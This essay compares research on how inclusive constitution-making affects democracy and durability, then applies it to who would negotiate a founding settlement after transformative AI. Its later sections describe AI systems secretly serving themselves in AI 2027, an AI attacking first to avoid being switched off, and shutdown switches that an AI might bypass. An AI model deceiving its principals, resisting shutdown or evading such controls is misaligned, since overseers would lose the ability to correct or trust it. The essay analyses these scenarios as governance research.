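They point to three processes that consulted the public on an unusual scale. Iceland's, which began in 2010, produced a draft that never came into force, and Chile's consultations of 2016 led to no new constitution. Egypt adopted a new constitution in 2012, but the army suspended it about six months later.

Egypt also shows how the coders of these constitutions scored inclusion. Its constituent assembly initially included members from all the major groups, so the first stage scored 2. Islamists then dominated the debate, which scored 1. Ratification scored 0 because the non-Islamist members had withdrawn and their parties boycotted the referendum. The coders looked for signs that a group was missing, which are easier to find than proof that everyone was present. They treated a boycott the same as an exclusion, so the scores, like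 Nilsson's research on peace agreements, cannot show whether inviting one more group would have helped.

Eisenstadt and Maboudi write that participation without inclusion is "doomed to failure". This claim is too strong, because only one of the 195 constitutions, Egypt's, was made through a process that counts as participatory but not inclusive. The 195 do not include Iceland's and Chile's attempts, since neither country adopted a text.

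Inclusion and participation are also hard to tell apart. Eisenstadt and Maboudi present Tunisia as a case of high inclusion and low participation. But the 2015 article used Tunisia as an example of participation, and the Tunisian assembly collected more than 2,100 suggestions from the public at 44 meetings.

Participation is a better predictor of what a constitution says. Among the same 195 texts, those from more participatory processes contained more of ten listed democratic provisions, such as judicial independence and freedom of expression. Inclusion made no consistent difference. Governments can ignore democratic provisions, which may be why the two results differ. NOREF, a Norwegian peacebuilding centre, warns against assuming that an inclusive process automatically leads to inclusive content and outcomes.

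Eisenstadt, Maboudi and Olawole (2020), in *Consensual Constitution-Writing Over Consensus Institutions*, suggest that having all major groups take part in the negotiations could do more to reduce conflict than the choice between power-sharing and majority rule.

### Agreements among rival parties

Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, argue that new constitutions strengthen liberal democracy when political leaders with different supporters have to agree on them. By liberal democracy they mean fair elections, courts and legislatures that can restrain the government, and citizens who can use their civil liberties. When no party can write the rules alone, each has a reason to include protections against the others, and these parties can later organise resistance if a government breaks those protections.

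An earlier version by Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018) describes the test in detail. It covers 131 constitutions from 1900 to 2015 that countries adopted or mainly used while they were democracies. A constitution counted as an agreement among rivals if at least two independent parties or groups had seats in the body that made it and the decision rule required at least two of them to agree. Seventy-one met this test, including South Africa's 1996 constitution, which the ANC could not pass alone.

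The researchers compared each country's score on a liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, before and after the new constitution.

| Who could approve the text | Average, ten years before | Average, ten years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more parties had to agree | 0.234 | 0.504 | +0.270 |
| One party or leader could decide | 0.213 | 0.319 | +0.106 |

Both groups improved, but the first improved by 0.164 more. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography. It assumes that the two groups would have improved by the same amount without the agreements.

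The extra gain fell to about 0.10 when the researchers controlled for the age of the democracy, the decade and population. When they added income, which also reduced the number of cases, the gain was 0.08 and no longer significant at the 5% level. Consultation and referendums had no significant effect in any version of the analysis. In the version with the 0.10 gain, the range for consultation runs from about -0.11 to +0.05, so consultation is unlikely to help as much as agreement among parties.

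The gain also faded. It was statistically clear for the first four to six years and had disappeared by the sixth to eighth year, depending on the version. The researchers expected this, because a party that wins enough power can go back on the bargain. Tunisia's later history fits this pattern. In 2021, seven years after the rival parties agreed on the constitution, President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and in 2022 he replaced the constitution with one of his own.

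It is hard to tell whether the agreement or the balance of power behind it explains the result. Parties of similar strength have to compromise on a constitution, but they can also restrain one another afterwards, whatever the text says. The definition is also loose. Chile's 2021 Convention would have met it because the groups on the left needed one another's votes, even though they did not need the right's. A better measure would be whether the main opponents had to agree.

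Much of the apparent conflict with the 2015 study comes from its coding. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer point out that specially elected assemblies wrote the constitutions of Sweden (1974), Bulgaria (1991), the Czech Republic (1993) and Finland (2000) without direct citizen involvement. Under the 2015 study's rules, such free elections would earn the top score for public participation in drafting. If an elected assembly counts as representation instead, all three studies support giving seats to a range of groups, and none gives good evidence that a referendum can make up for leaving them out. A related article, *Constitution Making and Liberal Democracy*, likewise argues that in existing electoral democracies only cooperation among elected representatives is likely to bring the improvement.

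The studies' findings still differ on how long the benefit lasts. In the 2015 study, an open process had a larger effect in years eight to ten than in the first three. The findings may differ because the 2015 study includes constitutions that never governed a democracy.

### How long constitutions last

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutional survival instead of democracy. Their paper *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) covers constitutions from 1789 onwards and records 571 replacements. The average lifespan was 17 years. About 7% did not last two years, and only 19% were expected to last 50. The average was about 12 years in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. They later reported in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than 19 years.

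Their theory is that, because no outside authority enforces a constitution, a president who breaks it will be stopped only if enough people recognise the violation and expect others to resist too. An inclusive process should make both more likely. *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, from the Comparative Constitutions Project, says that people who took part will know the text better and may become attached to it.

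The evidence for this part of the theory is thin. The 2007 paper had no direct measure of who took part in drafting, so it used two substitutes: whether a foreign power had occupied the country around the time of drafting, and whether the country was becoming more democratic. Occupation made no clear difference to how long constitutions lasted, while moves toward democracy were associated with slightly longer-lasting ones. Constitutions approved by voters or an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, and even the result for democracies was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

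Ease of amendment mattered far more. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend. Constitutions that gave a court the power to review whether laws were constitutional were also much less likely to be replaced. The US Constitution is a famous exception because it has lasted even though it is hard to amend and was drafted in closed sessions.

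The 2007 paper cites Iraq's 2005 constitution as an example of damaged legitimacy because Sunni leaders had stayed out of the process, but that constitution has now lasted longer than average.

The three scholars argue that constitutional stability generally helps a democracy, because parties and courts need time to develop under fixed rules. But they do not consider a constitution's long life good in itself, and they mention Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution should expire after nineteen years so that the dead do not govern the living.

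Comparing this research with the work on democracy is also difficult because "inclusion" has several meanings. The Comparative Constitutions Project treats a process as inclusive if an elected assembly wrote the text or voters approved it, so a constitution could qualify even if a major group boycotted both the election and the referendum. McEvoy and Todd (2023) note that scholars have not agreed on what counts as inclusion or who should be included.

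### The dispute over public consultation

In 2014 the political scientist Donald Horowitz said there was "not even a scintilla of evidence" that wide public participation made constitutions more durable or more democratic. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi quoted him and presented their study as such evidence. Horowitz's main example is Indonesia, where legislators rewrote the constitution slowly and by consensus between 1999 and 2002. He called their process inclusive but not participatory, and thought a more participatory one would probably have produced a less democratic text.

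Sceptics doubt that drafters use what the public tells them. Jon Elster, a theorist of constitution-making, argued that few of the public's ideas reach the final draft, so he preferred to involve the public at the beginning and the end, with a narrower process in between. In Iraq, the public's submissions reached the drafting committee too late to matter. Party leaders usually decide whether to consult people and what to do with the answers, so a strong party can keep the suggestions it likes and drop the rest. Jennifer Widner's earlier research, which Eisenstadt and colleagues discuss, found no link between consultation and better protection of political rights.

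Consultation does sometimes change the text. Martin (2025), in *Elite Fractures, Public Capture*, cites several countries where drafters revised a published draft after hearing from the public. People can also respond more usefully when they have a draft to read, which is an argument for consulting them after one has been written. Horowitz has similarly warned that consultation without concrete proposals can distract the people who have to decide.

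The second objection is that countries already becoming democratic choose open processes, a version of the selection problem that also affects research on peace agreements. Eisenstadt and colleagues answer that only 40% of the countries with open processes had a Polity score above zero beforehand, while 80% did afterwards. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a country with a low score may already be moving towards democracy when the process starts.

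They also tried to isolate the effect of the process by using data on general strikes. Countries with more strikes in the three years before a new constitution tended to have more open processes, and the differences in openness predicted by strikes were still associated with more democracy. The test works only if strikes affect later democracy solely through the openness of the process. That is hard to believe, since a general strike can also bring down a government or force it to hold elections.

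Supporters of consultation can still argue that it gives a constitution legitimacy, meaning that people accept it as rightfully binding. Martin reports that recent research links public participation to legitimacy, although the relationship is more complicated than people once assumed. He cites work by Ran Hirschl and Alexander Hudson that finds the link even when the public's input did not affect the text. Participation may, however, reduce trust in government. In Uganda, Devra Moehler found that taking part in constitution-making taught citizens about democracy but also made them more sceptical of their government, which is not necessarily bad for a democracy. ConstitutionNet's *Practical Considerations for Public Participation in Constitution-Building*, a guide for practitioners, acknowledges that nobody yet understands well whether or how participation brings its claimed benefits.

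Consultation is useful to the people who write a constitution if it makes the public accept a text they did not influence. Martin's study of 300 constitutions from 1974 to 2021 supports this suspicion. Governments consulted the public, by means other than a vote, on 121 of them. In democracies, they were more likely to do so when one faction controlled the process or when newcomers wanted public backing for a break with the past. In autocracies, consultation was more common under governments that had well-organised parties or justified their rule by its results. Martin interprets consultation in these autocracies as an attempt to preserve existing arrangements for sharing power.

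Some of the largest consultations took place in dictatorships. In 1977 the Soviet authorities organised about 1.5 million meetings to discuss a draft constitution, and Cuba's government reported that 78% of the population took part in meetings on its draft in 2018. In Eritrea, more than 400,000 people debated a draft in the 1990s. An assembly ratified the constitution in 1997, but the government never put it into force.

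## Who would negotiate a founding settlement after transformative AI

Past founding negotiations followed wars, uprisings or the failure of an older constitution, but some writers expect a future one to follow the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They think it could shift power so quickly that governments would need new basic rules, and that those rules might last far longer than any constitution so far. Much of this work comes from Forethought, a research organisation whose writers describe many of their conclusions as tentative.

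### Why they expect a negotiation

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a century of technological progress happening in a decade, after AI systems take over the research that improves AI. They expect several problems to arrive together, including the concentration of power, the entrenchment of particular values and the treatment of AI agents.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme version. Whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, has to decide whose instructions it will follow. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI soon led to AI far more capable than any human, that board might be able to disarm every army and claim the resources of space, which would make it a de facto world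 government. The founding negotiation would then be the one that set up the board, perhaps years earlier and among people who thought they were planning a research project. Forethought treats this as one possibility among several. AI progress might instead slow down, competitors might catch up, or an AI with the wrong goals might take control.

The first rules matter so much in these accounts because nobody may be able to change them later. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) draws on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman to explain how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent:

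1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AI the means, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AI in several places so that nobody can destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still read the text in the same way.

The essay compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The first step requires people to reliably give an AI the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do.

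An early rule for sharing out star systems, whether by auction or by first arrival, could matter more than almost anything negotiated afterwards. Sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If a settled system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first could keep it indefinitely.

### Nine founders and one majority

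Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed proposal for who would be invited. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips, which gives them "hard power", in the note's words. Taiwan is also essential to the chip supply, but the plan leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. China is not a founder because the United States would presumably refuse.

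Votes would follow shares in the project.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that agree to stop training the most advanced models themselves | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four allies could block them. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds vote requirement by itself. Only the need for six founders to agree would then stop it from making major decisions alone.

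The note admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine countries have roughly 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. *AGI and World Government* gives three reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a global body. First, the United States would not give up that much power. Second, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, against 31% in the countries most likely to join. Third, going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone increases it only about tenfold.

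The first reason is strong. The survey result could equally justify binding principles like those South Africa's parties agreed in 1993, which limited a majority without excluding it. The multiplication is the weakest of the three because it assumes the missing seven billion people are like the rest. They include nearly everyone in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, whose interests the nine governments have no particular reason to defend. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, instead calls for "globally legitimate" decisions about advanced AI.

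A related idea is to hold a convention once a panel of experts judges that explosive progress is about to begin. The United States would pause its most advanced AI work for a month and host talks on subjects from new weapons to the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, a condition much like requiring a ceasefire before peace talks. The delegates would mainly offer advice, and the United States would probably make the final decisions. A month is also very short, given that the Philadelphia Convention took almost four months to design a government for thirteen states.

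### The precedents they use

Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States chose a small founding group in 1964 because it wanted a quick agreement. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European support was necessary. On certain matters the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

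The other members accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The United States had promised to renegotiate, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40% and took management of the system away from an American company. The draft AGI treaty copies this approach, with final arrangements due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill argues more generally that any major new institution of this kind should be explicitly temporary.

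This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on the strongest member still needing the others when the renegotiation starts. In the 1960s the United States wanted goodwill in its contest with the Soviet Union and needed ground stations in other countries. A country that controlled far more capable AI than anyone else might need neither. In 2005 Iraq's constitution promised Sunni Arabs a review, but the parties that had won had little reason to let it change anything. Forethought points out, however, that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which is a reason to settle the terms early.

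The United Nations is a precedent for a founding settlement shaped mainly by a few powerful states. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed the outline in 1944, with the Americans and British doing most of the work. Countries could take part in the UN if they had joined the Allies by 1 March 1945. The US State Department chose which civil society groups could attend the San Francisco conference, and did not invite supporters of world government or isolationists. The groups that attended got human rights and education into the text, but the great powers ignored them on the veto. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can still block any amendment to the Charter.

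Intelsat and the UN were both agreements among allies. A negotiation between the United States and China would be more like the talks in South Africa or Northern Ireland, where enemies had to negotiate with each other. Forethought's work draws much less on such cases.

### Moral views and machines at the table

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a bargain among moral views, with little reference to past negotiations. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary human life, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. The possibility of such a bargain is a reason to include many people, even those with no power to disrupt a settlement, because if only a few people hold power, it is less likely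 that any of them has the right values to bring to the bargain.

The essay also explains how this could go wrong. A majority could ban things that only a minority values. One party could extract concessions by threatening to create something another finds terrible, such as mass cruelty to animals. The result of any bargain also depends on each party's power and on what happens if they fail to agree.

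*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is much less hopeful about who would bargain. It extrapolates from trends in AI rather than comparing past settlements. Voters have no part in the negotiations in either of its two endings. In one, the American and Chinese governments let their AI systems negotiate a treaty and build a joint successor to enforce it, but the systems secretly serve themselves and humanity does not survive. In the other, a small committee of American officials and company executives controls the strongest AI, and that AI makes its own bargain with a Chinese AI that no longer serves its government.

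The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would deal openly with AI systems that have their own goals, by letting them own property, make contracts and sue. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) starts from such an AI without these rights, which people can switch off or retrain at will. The AI may be safest if it attacks first, and people who expect this have a reason to act first themselves. Both sides then do worse than if they had left each other alone, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If AI systems had these rights, each side would gain from a long series of small exchanges and would lose the later ones if it attacked.

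This argument for AI rights rests mainly on game theory and uses the same logic as inviting an armed group to peace talks because it is dangerous. It works only while people have something to sell that is easier for an AI to buy than to take. The proposed rights are those of a business partner, so they would not by themselves give an AI a vote or a seat at a founding negotiation.

Giving AI systems seats would raise two further problems. First, an AI can be copied, so if each copy had a vote, whoever ran the most copies would have control. *AGI and World Government* recommends fixed voting shares for countries partly because digital populations could grow so fast. Second, a company can shape the goals of an AI it trains, so the AI might be no more independent than the southern delegates President Hadi picked for Yemen's dialogue.

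### If the excluded can no longer fight, strike or vote no

In most of the cases since 1787, the powerful gave seats or concessions to people who could otherwise hurt them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this pressure without a sudden takeover. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of that work, governments and companies have one less reason to respond to people, who also lose the means to make them respond.

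Some earlier cases would have looked different if the stronger side had not needed human cooperation.

| Group | Its leverage | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Small American states, 1787 | They could refuse to join the union | A central government that did not need their taxes or soldiers |
| Ulster Workers' Council, 1974 | Its members could shut down the power stations | Power stations that run without them |
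| Inkatha, 1994 | Its absence made a peaceful election in Natal impossible | Automated police and soldiers |
| Chilean voters, 2022 and 2023 | They could reject the drafts | No technology as such, but someone has to honour the result |

Afghanistan's army collapsed in 2021 partly because its soldiers stopped believing in the government they were defending. An army of machines would not have that weakness, so a ruler who commanded one would have less reason to invite opponents to talks.

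One reply is that countries with leverage now should use it. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make if the United States wanted to build AGI alone. They could withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets, forbid their citizens to work on American projects or build a rival, and some might even attack data centres. Until one side is far ahead, the race could make outsiders more dangerous, so Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. This is a good reason for governments to negotiate early, but it offers little to countries without chips or to citizens whose governments no longer need them.

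Technical controls can also give countries leverage. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six agreed. A small country would then have a veto that did not depend on its army. But half the computing power would be in the United States, and the switches would have to keep working against an AI that might be better than any engineer at bypassing them.

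A more optimistic reply is that the powerful will be rich enough to be generous. Even a weak wish to help others could lead people to give a lot once they have satisfied their own wants. *Convergence and Compromise* takes this argument seriously but finds modest support for it today. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth could earn. In a vastly richer world, 6% might be enough to end poverty, but the recipients would have no say in the giving and no way to object if it stopped.

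Finally, AI could help weak groups as well as strong ones. Good advisers would have helped Yemen's independent delegates, who had little time to prepare, and voters with their own AI systems might notice early that they were losing influence. This is plausible as long as elections and courts still bind the people in power. If they do not, better advice would give weak groups much less leverage than being able to stop the power stations.

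### Repair, and the people who cannot attend

Past settlements were bearable partly because later generations could repair them. The Philadelphia Convention protected slavery, and it took three-quarters of a century and a civil war to undo that. If soldiers and police had been unable to disobey the Constitution, and its framers had still been around to interpret it, slavery might never have been abolished. *Persistent Path-Dependence* uses the American founders as an example of people whose liberal values might last for an extremely long time if the United States wins the race to build advanced AI. Had such AI existed in 1787, the mistakes they wrote into the Constitution might have lasted just as long.

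A permanent settlement would not need to silence its critics. The essay argues that people will probably design most future minds, and that a regime could give those minds preferences that make them content with the regime. Comparative studies of constitutions offer little guidance here, because they cover populations that could still change their views.

The other difference is that many of those affected could not take part, because future people do not exist yet and animals cannot negotiate. *AGI and World Government* argues that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent either group, so widening the membership would do little for them. That is true, but it is not a reason to exclude the billions of living people who could take part.

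*Convergence and Compromise* adds that much moral progress came from groups who protested, organised and went on strike. Chickens cannot do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might be in a similar position if their makers designed them never to complain, and it is still unclear whether AI systems can suffer. A convener could appoint trustees to speak for those who cannot, but nobody could vote a bad trustee out. It may be safer to leave some matters undecided, such as who owns other star systems, until more of the people and minds concerned can take part.

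### The talks of autumn 2026

Governments are already discussing advanced AI, on a much smaller scale. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

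On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control and to support outside testing "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed alongside heads of government, which companies had not done in any of the earlier negotiations.

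None of these talks was a founding negotiation, because none allocated power or resources, and the Paris text creates no body with authority over its signatories. A country therefore gives up little by staying out. Bessent joined the discussion in Paris, but the United States did not sign.
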